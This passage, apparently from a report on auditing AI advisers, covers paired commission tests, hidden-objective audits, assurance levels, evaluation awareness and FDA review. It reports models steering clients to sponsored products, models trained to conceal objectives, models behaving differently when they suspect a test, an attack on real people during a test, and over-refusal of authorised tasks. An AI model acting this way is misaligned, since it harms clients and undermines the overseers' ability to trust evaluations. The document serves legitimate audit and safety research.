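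Documents are weaker evidence of what a language model will do with its instructions. Wu, Liu and colleagues used a system prompt to tell the models they tested to act only in the customer's interest. Many of the models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. An auditor who read only the system prompt would have approved of it and missed this effect. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

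### Changing only the commission

The paired test, which the previous section described for patients' race, works for commissions too. Take 500 realistic clients who each need a savings product. The auditor runs every client through the adviser twice, changing only whether the deployer earns a commission on product A. Suppose the recommendations come out like this:

| | With commission: product A | With commission: something else |
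|---|---|---|
| Without commission: product A | 150 | 10 |
| Without commission: something else | 40 | 300 |

The adviser recommends product A to 160 of the 500 clients (32%) without the commission and to 190 (38%) with it, a net rise of six percentage points. The recommendation is the same in 450 pairs. In the other 50, it switches to product A, the paid product, 40 times and away from it 10 times.

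Language models vary their answers from one run to the next, so some recommendations would have changed anyway. But chance should move about as many clients towards product A as away from it. McNemar's test measures how lopsided the changes are by squaring the difference between the two numbers and dividing by their sum:

(40 − 10)² ÷ (40 + 10) = 900 ÷ 50 = 18

If the commission made no difference, a result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and a result of 18 or more about once in 40,000 tests. Pairing makes the evidence much stronger. If the auditor had found the same 32% and 38% in two separate groups of 500 clients, the equivalent statistic would have been about 4, because the groups might have differed in other ways.

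The test is also cheap, because no expert has to decide which product was best for anyone and software can compare the answers. This makes it practical to run enough pairs to detect small shifts, which can affect many people. A net shift of one percentage point would mean 10,000 extra sales of product A in a million recommendations, and a test with 500 pairs would usually miss it. If a tenth of recommendations change between runs, as in the example, the auditor would need about 8,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. Auditors should also break down the results by type of client. Wu, Liu and colleagues found that models recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor.

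The auditor has to change the commission where it affects the advice. If ranking software moves paid products to the top of the list before the list reaches the model, deleting a sentence about commissions from the system prompt will not change the advice, and a biased adviser will pass. The auditor needs a working copy of the whole system, with the commission changed in the database that the ranking software uses. Even this test would probably have missed Schwab's cash allocation if managers had set the amount in advance and the program only applied it.

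A paired test can find a bias that isn't written down anywhere. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested eight models from eight companies as advisers to a fictional firm that was deciding whether to cut an investment. The firm's chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials, the firm was on track to exceed this target. In the other half, it was on track to fall $30,000 short, so cutting research or marketing could save the bonus. Two sentences in the system prompt set whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. Every version of the prompt included an instruction to be objective.

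Across 5,757 trials, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the investment's budget when a bonus was threatened. The increase was 4.3% for models that reported to the auditor and 3.5% for those that reported to the board. The gap between the chief executive and the auditor is suggestive at best, because chance would produce one that large about one time in 15. A follow-up experiment gave more convincing evidence. The increase was 12.2% when the bonus belonged to the model's own boss and 4.2% when it belonged to another executive.

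So and Imas also included a placebo, an equipment purchase that could not affect the bonus, and in that case the threatened target had no detectable effect. Auditors would do well to copy this, because it helps to show that a model is reacting to the money and not just to bad news. The size of the effect is less useful, because only five of the eight models showed it and So and Imas had used pilot tests to choose models that they expected to differ in how strongly they responded. They call the models "frontier", but several, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini, were small or old by 2026. Still, a bank could plausibly tell its AI adviser that it reports to the head of sales, without anyone intending to bias the advice.

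Errors in a test can be larger than the bias it is meant to measure. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight experiments on twelve models and confirmed the main result, with ten open-weight models recommending the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. Their first attempt had given 4.7%, because a grading model ran out of space before it reached a verdict. Another error put the rate of concealed sponsorship at 3% when they expected about 96%. The grading model had been reading the other model's private reasoning and, when it found the word "sponsor" there, counted the user as informed. Neither error crashed the software, and both made the models look far more loyal than they were. An auditor should therefore first run the test on an adviser with a known bias, to check that the test detects it.

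### Searching for a hidden objective

A developer could also train a model to favour certain products and deny doing so, and the system prompt would not reveal it. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find this kind of hidden objective. It trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers, even when users would not want the result, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send it messages, failed.

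Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried this on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the investigator used only ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, in which another model wrote varied passages of text for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools for inspecting a model's internals did worse than the best tool. The result also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour, which a real auditor would not know.

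Even 58% is generous, since a real auditor can't list ten suspicions and count it as a success if one is right. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator would probably do better. It also found self-promotion reliably by talking to the models, because that behaviour turned up in ordinary answers. A bias towards paid products should turn up there too, which would make it easier to find than a secret geopolitical loyalty, as long as the auditor includes the paid products among the options.

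Finding a hidden objective is strong evidence against an adviser, but a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence in its favour. For most products, auditors should run this search after their other tests, because a deployer who wants to sell more annuities can add a line to the system prompt, which is much easier than training a model to conceal an objective.

### What should count as loyal

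A deployer whose adviser shifts six points towards a product that pays a commission can reasonably reply that it disclosed the commission, and can ask how anyone knows the product was worse for those clients. The auditor needs criteria for loyalty to judge these replies.

In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) mainly have assistants like Siri and Alexa in mind. They call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent and prioritises users' interests. They argue that developers should eliminate clear conflicts, such as recommendations that earn the developer money, and prominently display any that remain. Developers should also reveal the system's goals so that users or auditors can compare them with the users' own. Preferably, users could adjust trade-offs, such as the one between price and privacy, and ideally the system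 would learn their values from their choices.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published a proposal in August 2026 to make loyalty a legal duty. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, want Congress to make developers and deployers of AI agents fiduciaries, starting with regulated fields such as health care and finance. These companies would have four obligations:

- disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions;
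- not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine users' interests;
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The duty would apply only when an agent acts with authority the user has delegated to it. That seems to exclude chatbots that only give advice, including the one Graciela Dela Torre used.

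Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, locates loyalty in the developer's conduct instead of the system's behaviour. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits has breached her duty even if the investment does well. For Lange, a developer that trains an assistant to keep users engaged, because engagement brings in revenue, has the same sort of conflict even if no user is harmed. It must eliminate the conflict if possible. Otherwise it must neutralise it, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the training, and by keeping records for independent reviewers. If neither works, it must stop the activity. (The SEC proposed a similar rule for investment firms' software in 2023 but withdrew it in 2025.)

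This seems right about who is to blame, since the models in the flight experiments were doing what their deployer had encouraged. But an auditor who checked only the companies' conduct would miss biases like those So and Imas found, which can arise without a conflict of interest affecting the developer's decisions. Auditors therefore need to check the models' behaviour as well.

### Is disclosure enough?

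The case for disclosure is stronger than these proposals suggest. Maier and colleagues added a request of about thirty tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to the user's message, asking for a neutral comparison table first. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1% in the open-weight models and from 53% to zero in two older OpenAI models. A traveller who knew about both the sponsorship and this request could have almost cancelled the sponsorship's effect. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, by Sally Hubbard, accepts disclosure as one of two options for policymakers, who should ensure either that agents work for users or that users understand when an agent is working for a corporation.

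But most advice is harder to compare than flights. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the user of an agent may never see the options it rejected. Schwab's clients could see how much cash they held, but they would have needed Schwab's internal analysis to know what holding it cost them. People in trouble are also less likely to shop around. Maier and colleagues gave the two OpenAI models system prompts that told them to promote payday lenders, then had a user describe financial distress. The models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials. Maier and colleagues thought that neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites would solve that problem.

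Aguirre and colleagues object, more practically, that companies will either bury disclosures in terms of use or display so many that people ignore them, as they do with European privacy notices. They still include disclosure in their own criteria, so they can't think it worthless. Lange treats telling users about a conflict as a separate duty of candour that doesn't remove the conflict. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, bases the test of what to disclose on whether a reasonable person would consider the adviser compromised, given who owns it and who pays for it.

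An auditor can test a deployer's claim that disclosure is enough. The auditor would show the disclosure notice to half the participants in a trial and compare the two groups' choices. If both groups buy the paid product equally often, the notice isn't protecting clients.

### Best interest without an agreed measure

The other reply is harder to answer. Erickson accepts that people's best interests vary with culture and circumstances, and that they can conflict with what people ask for. The criteria run into this problem too. If an adviser learns a client's values from her choices, as Aguirre and colleagues recommend, and she panics and sells whenever the market falls, it will learn to help her do that. The Stanford proposal forbids only steering that "materially" undermines the user's interests, so somebody still has to decide what those interests are. Lange avoids the problem at first by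 treating a conflicted decision as a breach whatever its results. But one of Lange's remedies is to review training against "user-interest criteria", and somebody would have to write those criteria.

The Capitol Forum's opinion piece *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* replies that if companies can't ensure that their agents act in good faith, that is a case against deploying the agents. This conclusion is hasty, because human financial advisers are allowed to practise even though nobody has fully specified good faith for them either.

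A paired test avoids much of the difficulty. A retired teacher, a day trader and a Muslim who avoids interest have different best interests, but the bank's commission shouldn't affect the advice any of them receives. The auditor can set a limit in advance, such as a net shift of one percentage point, and require the whole confidence interval to fall below it. In the example with 500 clients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.3 to 8.7 points, so the adviser fails. The test wouldn't catch an adviser whose advice is equally bad with or without a commission, but that would be a failure of care, which the tests in the previous section address.

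Another approach is to write the duties into a contract and test whether the adviser keeps to it. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) turns loyalty into specific promises, such as not letting a vendor's payments influence a recommendation without disclosing them. In the tests, gpt-4o-mini received such a contract and a file describing what the user had authorised. An AI judge passed it in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business scenarios. Greenwood attributes failures to excessive caution, with the model refusing tasks the user had authorised.

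These results are weak evidence about conflicts of interest, because only three of the 47 scenarios tested for them. The model passed all three, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%. That figure comes from the calculation behind the rule of three, since the rule itself is too rough for so few tests. The contract is the more useful contribution, because it gives an auditor something definite to test. The large developers have not offered one so far. Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none of them accepted such duties.

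### Following the client's information

An adviser can recommend the right products and still misuse what it learns about the client. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare this to a lawyer who trades stocks using a client's secrets, which is a breach even if the client loses nothing. A bank might keep its clients' conversations secure but search them for people desperate enough to accept an expensive loan. A security test would find no leak, so the auditor has to check how the company uses the information as well as who can access it.

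The auditor should first map where the client's information could go. When Dela Torre uploaded her lawyers' letters to ChatGPT, for example, copies might have gone into her chat history, the system's memory of her, logs that staff read to find faults, or data for training later models. If the chatbot searches the web, it can also send details out in its search queries. For each destination, the auditor needs to know who can read the information, what they may use it for and when they must delete it.

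The next step is to compare the map with the contracts. According to Greenwood, companies that sell software to law firms commonly agree to act only on the firm's instructions, to keep its data confidential and not to use that data for unrelated training. They also give the firm the right to have its data deleted and to audit how the company handles it. The terms for consumer chatbots generally leave more of the risk with the user. Both kinds of product may run on the same model, so an audit of the model can't establish whether a particular product keeps client information confidential.

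The terms can also affect what a court will protect, as they did when prosecutors obtained Bradley Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Not all courts treat chatbots as Heppner's judge did. Greenwood cites *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a 2026 case in which a federal court in Michigan protected legal materials that a litigant without a lawyer had prepared with AI. Dela Torre's own drafts may therefore be more likely to be protected than the letters from her lawyers.

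The auditor can use marked records to check whether the company handles client information as its contracts require. These are records of invented clients, each containing a detail that exists nowhere else, such as a made-up street name. The auditor enters them into the product and searches for those details in outgoing traffic, staff logs, suppliers' records and other clients' conversations. The auditor then asks the company to delete an invented client and searches again.

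A paired test can show whether information given for one purpose has been used for another. The auditor invents two clients who are identical, except that one discusses a cancer diagnosis with the adviser in March. In June both ask the same company for a loan. If the client with cancer gets a worse offer, the diagnosis has probably reached the lending side. The auditor should also try versions in which the client never mentions cancer but buys a wig and cancels a gym membership, since Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that agents can infer illness or financial distress from data they collected for other tasks. A difference in treatment is a breach only if the client did not agree to that use of her information. A client who asks for a retirement plan, for example, may want the adviser to take her illness into account.

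Checking how client information is handled becomes harder once the information leaves the deployer. If a supplier has a copy, the auditor may have to rely on the supplier's contract or on another auditor's report. Checking whether the information was used for training is harder still, because a model can learn from a record without ever repeating it. If the model reveals nothing when asked about the made-up street, that proves very little, so the auditor has to search the training data for the street name.

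## What auditors need to see and how long their findings hold

Only the company that trained a model can let an auditor search its training data, and the clinic or law firm that offers an AI adviser is rarely that company. For most advisers, one developer trains the model, another turns it into a product by adding a system prompt, a search tool and a chat window, and the deployer connects the product to its own forms, staff and opening hours. An auditor can examine the model, the product, or the product as one site uses it. These are three different audits, though the deployer may advertise its adviser as "independently audited" after any of them.

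### The model, the product and the clinic

A clinic might use a symptom chatbot whose underlying model recognised 99 of 100 emergencies in an audit. The product's developer doesn't want the chatbot to send people to hospital on its own authority, so the system prompt instructs it to mark emergencies as urgent and tell patients that a nurse will call. That may be a sensible design, but at this clinic a nurse reads the urgent queue only from nine to five on weekdays, which covers 40 of the week's 168 hours. If emergencies arrive evenly through the week, about three-quarters of them come in when no nurse is reading the queue. The model would pass again if retested, because it still recognises the emergencies.

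An audit result from one clinic can't be assumed to apply to another, because a clinic with a nurse on duty all night could safely use a product that is unsafe at a clinic without one.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole from one part of it or from a simplified copy. They describe four ways to make this mistake:

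- The auditor examines a company's best-known system and misses a riskier one, such as a version made for a particular customer.
- The company changes the prompt, filters or tools after the audit, or the auditor tested a setup that customers never had.
- Each part is safe alone but the assembly isn't, as at the clinic.
- The public product is secure, but the storage and internal systems behind it aren't.

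One proposed remedy is to audit the company as a whole. For an AI adviser, the most important layer is the site where clients get the advice and act on it. The layers above it still need auditing, because a clinic cannot find out whether a model has a hidden objective. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if that model has also been audited. Each audit report should therefore name the layer it covers, or every auditor may assume that another has checked the rest.

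### What each kind of access supports

| What the auditor can see | What the auditor can conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | How often this version gave bad advice on these cases | Why it did so, and whether clients get the same version |
| System prompts and logs | What clients really ask, what instructions the deployer gave, whether the tested setup is the one in use | Biases from training, and anything nobody logged |
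| Model internals | Whether there are signs of a hidden objective, or of the model treating the case as a test | What people at the site do with the advice |
| Company records and staff | What the company knew, who pays it, which results it kept to itself, how people really work | How the system will respond to a new case |

For some questions, access to a model's internals is the most powerful kind of access an auditor can have. In Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective, the one team that failed could only send messages to the model. But a model's internals don't show facts about the workplace, such as when the nurse goes home. At most clinics and law firms, an auditor would probably learn more from the system prompt, a few hundred logged conversations and an hour with the receptionist.

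Logs are also the most sensitive material, because they contain clients' illnesses, debts and legal troubles. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, where a small team reads the other side's secrets in a closed environment and takes no part in decisions those secrets could influence. The environment should stop the audited company from watching the tests, so it can't prepare for the next round. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to hold the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

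A deployer can show auditors its own logs and let them interview its staff, but it can't give them access to a model it rents. The auditor of a law firm's research tool may need agreements with three companies, and the largest has the least incentive to accommodate a single law firm.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on these differences in access, so that readers of an audit know how much to rely on it. They wrote the scheme for "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

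| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Answers from several versions, the ability to turn safety filters off, some internal documents and interviews | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Partial access to internals, samples of logs, incident history, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
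| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The biggest practical step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for what it did. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, checks that staff followed the release procedure, and confirms that the audited model is the one customers get. These checks would catch a company that ran ten tests and reported only the best three, but not one that was hiding a whole system.

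In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year if companies invested in protecting trade secrets and in common methods. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in early and late 2027, but only with a lot of investment. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

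Much of this doesn't fit a clinic or a law firm, and Brundage and colleagues exclude companies that only deploy other people's models. The upper levels mostly cover secret training runs, which clinics don't conduct, and stolen models. The price is also too high for small firms, since $300,000 could exceed what a small law firm spends on software in a decade. But a developer with 2,000 clinics as customers could have its product audited once at AAL-1 prices, which would come to $150 to $300 per clinic. Each clinic would then need only a short check of its own settings and staffing.

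The scheme also lacks a category for loyalty to the client. It covers misuse by outsiders, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction. If a bank deliberately has its adviser favour the bank's own funds, the problem doesn't fit easily into any of these categories, because the adviser is doing what the bank intended.

The practice of stating an audit's assurance level still carries over. A clinic's version of AAL-1 might rest on the developer's documents and a set of test conversations. Its version of AAL-2 would add real logs, repeated tests, contracts and interviews. A patient would have good reason to trust the second audit more, but couldn't tell the two apart without a stated level.

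### Interviewing everyone involved

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a method that smaller organisations could use more readily. They borrow a distinction from accounting, in which an audit checks a company's records and assurance also covers the process that produced them. For AI, they want assurance to run from the first idea to daily use and to end in advice on how to improve. (Other researchers call all of this auditing, as they acknowledge.)

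The assessor starts with a chart showing who is responsible for what at each stage, then interviews each group with its own set of questions. The groups include managers, developers, the staff who use the system and the people it affects. The assessor compares their answers, data and test results against a rubric of good practice for each stage. The report follows a fixed template and includes recommendations. At the imaginary clinic, interviewing the nurse would reveal within minutes a fault that test questions to the model could never find.

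Kim and colleagues tried the method on a tool that labels business documents at a large private company and on one that a public agency uses to allocate housing help. They also interviewed six people with practical experience of assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method is sound, usable in different organisations and able to find problems specific to each system. They also found that the method needed more flexibility and that the timing of an assessment mattered.

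This evidence is modest. The researchers applied their own method in both trials, and the interviews could only show whether it looked usable to experts. Neither tool gives medical, legal or financial advice. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't established that a better process causes better results, so a firm could document its decisions well and still approve a bad adviser.

Independence is another weak point. They define a third party as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, could include a colleague from another department. Brundage and colleagues reject such in-house auditors, and also want auditors to keep assurance strictly separate from consulting. An assessor who recommends a fix and later returns to audit the system is partly assessing their own advice.

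### When the test questions leak

Even a well-equipped auditor can get a misleading result before release. The simplest cause is test cases ending up in the model's training data, so that the score partly measures memory. This can happen without cheating, because researchers publish their cases so that others can check them, and developers collect text from the web. An auditor who tests a product over the internet also sends every question to the company under audit.

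Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding "canary" data to the test files, which is distinctive content that shouldn't exist anywhere else. If a later model can reproduce the canary, the files have leaked, but a failure to reproduce it is only weak evidence that they haven't, because a model can train on data without being able to reproduce it.

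Fresh cases are a better defence. If a chatbot scores 92% on published cases and 80% on new ones that experts consider equally hard, the 80% is the better guide to how it will perform with patients. A developer that reads about its chatbot's failures on one asthma scenario can fix that scenario without improving its other advice on asthma, so the retest also needs asthma cases the developer has never seen.

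### When the test isn't like real use

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how AI agents at OpenAI handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six models in the study did worse in the tests. An unrealistic test can make a model look either better or worse than it is, though people usually worry that it will look better.

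One remedy is to replay real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They then counted the bad replies to forecast how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur after release. Their analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations.

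For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts got 7 of 13 right, which is about chance. But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour tracked for GPT-5.4, the replay's forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. For example, the model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast for this was 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

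Replays also often miss rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has only about one chance in ten of including it. The auditor still needs deliberately difficult cases to find such failures.

The best evidence is also private, and companies usually can't share it with outside auditors, as OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older chats instead, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A clinic may be better placed than an outside researcher because it has years of patients' messages to its nurses. With proper privacy protection, an auditor could run those messages through the chatbot at the clinic.

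### When the model suspects a test

Models have become good at recognising tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to rely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. The tests involved coding, mathematics and deliberate misbehaviour, but a tidy medical case with four lettered answers gives much the same cues. GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as tests no more often than real ones.

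Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before release. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one such test, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), which summarises AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

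A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% doesn't mean that 96% of the results were wrong. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring did. A false description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more worrying result from a small experiment in November. Given a task with a tempting dishonest shortcut, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result may also be more consistent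 with Hsu and Arnesen than it first appears, because the added line hinted at what was being measured.

Model internals can help auditors detect test awareness that a model hasn't put into words. Anthropic used them this way on Mythos 5.2, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43% of audit transcripts, the readings linked such awareness to a concrete choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed those choices, which anyone relying on the audit would need to know.

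In the worst case, an AI adviser recommends the commission-paying fund to real clients and the cheaper one to anyone who looks like an auditor. A paired test might miss this, because both versions of a test client look equally artificial. Auditors can make invented clients harder to spot by giving them typos, irrelevant complaints and half-remembered figures, and by using the same interface as real clients. They can also use peralice's method of repeating some cases with an added line explaining what the test measures. If the advice changes, the original score isn't a reliable estimate of the advice clients will get.

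Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thinks that nothing is real. They recreated the situation from a July 2026 AISI cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the recreation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications weren't sound. A failure in an artificial test shows that a product can fail, though not how often it will. A clean pass is weaker evidence if the model suspected that it was being tested.

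### How a finding expires

An audit can go out of date within months as the product and its users change. Suppose the clinic's chatbot passes a fair and realistic audit in May. In June the model's developer replaces the model. In July someone adds "keep answers short" to the system prompt, and the chatbot stops listing warning signs. In August the product gets web search and starts using pages that the auditor never saw. In September the clinic offers the chatbot to parents, who ask about babies, although every test patient in the audit was an adult.

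Williams and colleagues used data from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, or about one every two months. A single AAL-1 audit can take that long. Four would cost at least $1.2 million in eight months, so nobody will run a full audit for every new model. Williams and colleagues also found that the frequency of bad behaviour often varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to system prompts may explain part of that.

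Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse or drop to a lower level when they change. For the clinic, the statement might read:

- this model version and the system prompt of 3 May;
- no web search and no access to patients' records;
- adults writing in English about their own symptoms;
- a nurse who reads urgent messages within 30 minutes, day and night.

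The clinic can also use each line to decide when to call the auditor back. There is no consensus yet on how large a change requires a new audit. A sensible approach is to base the extent of the check on what changed. A new prompt could require rerunning several hundred stored cases overnight, with experts reading only the answers that got worse. Offering the chatbot to parents calls for new cases about children, and allowing a product to prescribe or trade justifies a full new audit. Under American medical device regulation, a manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to agree on some changes with the regulator in advance.

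The clinic can only report changes it knows about, so its contract should require the developer to announce them. The auditor can also send the same questions to the product every week and look for shifts in the answers. Brundage and colleagues recommend such automatic monitoring for whatever changes fastest, reviews after releases and serious incidents, and a deeper look at management once or twice a year.

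### Staged release, monitoring and withdrawal

Since no test before release is fully realistic, part of the audit has to continue among real clients. In a staged release, the clinic might start with 300 consultations and have a nurse read every answer before the patient does. If the chatbot makes a serious error in one consultation in 200, there is a 78% chance of at least one among those 300. Opening it to 100,000 patients straight away would produce about 500 serious errors. The next stage could be 3,000 consultations, enough to support a claim of fewer than one serious error in 1,000 if none occurs. Auditors can also plant errors to measure how many the nurse misses.

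After that, oversight depends on monitoring, which gets harder as the adviser gains more power to act. Developers often use one AI model to watch another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. AISI warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring work are weakening. A chatbot that only gives advice is easier to monitor because advice is all it does. But its transcripts don't show what happened next, and user ratings miss cases such as a patient who went to bed with a stroke after bad advice.

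The clinic therefore needs to follow up a sample of patients and make it easy for patients, families and emergency departments to report harm. Those reports should go to the clinic, the product's developer and the auditor. A mistake that looks like bad luck at one clinic may be the fifth of its kind across 2,000 clinics, and nobody will see the pattern if each clinic keeps its reports to itself.

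Finally, someone needs the authority to turn the chatbot off and a rule, agreed before release, for when to do so. The rule might be to turn it off after two confirmed serious errors of the same type in a month. The clinic can't always go back to the previous version, because the developer may have retired the model that passed the audit. The clinic should therefore keep enough nurses to answer the phone without the chatbot, even if it bought the chatbot to save on nurses.

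## Medicine: review of devices before sale, and the advice it leaves out

A regulator can require by law most of these checks, which a clinic would otherwise have to secure by contract. Medicine has the strictest example, premarket review, in which a regulator examines a product before a company may sell it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this review, and software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Much AI medical advice never reaches the FDA, either because the developer claims no medical purpose or because Congress has exempted software whose reasoning a doctor can check.

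### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Most Class I devices need no review before sale. For the rest, the evidence depends on the route:

| Route | Used for | What the manufacturer has to show | Standard fee, fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Mostly Class II devices that resemble one already on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to the older device, called the predicate; often no study in patients | $26,067 |
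| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness under specified controls; often some clinical data | $173,782 |
| Premarket approval | Class III devices | Clinical evidence that this particular device is safe and effective | $579,272 |

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). More than 96% of AI devices came through the 510(k) route, according to American Hospital Association figures reported by 24x7. This route requires the manufacturer to show that the product is about as good as an older one. The new product may therefore not need testing on patients if the older one was never tested on them.

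According to Medical Device Network, companies evaluate many of these devices mainly on past cases or fixed benchmarks, which the FDA says are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions in a clinic change. So an "FDA-cleared" product has rarely been through anything like the Swedish mammography trial.

### The doctor's tool and the patient's chatbot

In 2016 Congress took several kinds of software out of the legal definition of a device. The most important exemption here is for clinical decision support, software that helps a professional decide what to do. It has to meet four conditions:

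- it doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from instruments such as heart monitors;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline;
- its recommendations go to a health care professional;
- the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads scans can't qualify for the exemption, which helps explain why radiology dominates the FDA's list. A tool that reads a doctor's notes, suggests three diagnoses and links to its sources may well qualify, and its developer can then sell it without showing the FDA anything.

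This exemption writes the learned intermediary into law, but it requires only that doctors be able to check the advice. The radiologists misled in the mammogram experiment were able to check too, yet none of the four conditions requires a test of whether doctors actually do so.

The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. As Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains, the FDA considers whether the software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it, and whether the professional can review its reasoning. The main change concerns software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the 2022 version, such software generally counted as a device. The FDA now says that it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate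 and the software otherwise qualifies. This is sensible because doctors don't need to see inappropriate options listed as a formality, but it also removes one of the few prompts to think about alternatives.

A chatbot for patients can't use this exemption, because its recommendations don't go to a professional. A separate exemption covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA loosened its guidance on such "general wellness" products in the same month. Some wearables that estimate blood pressure, for example, can now avoid review if their makers don't present them as medical. The exemption clearly covers an app that tells people to sleep more, but not one that tells someone with chest pain to wait until morning.

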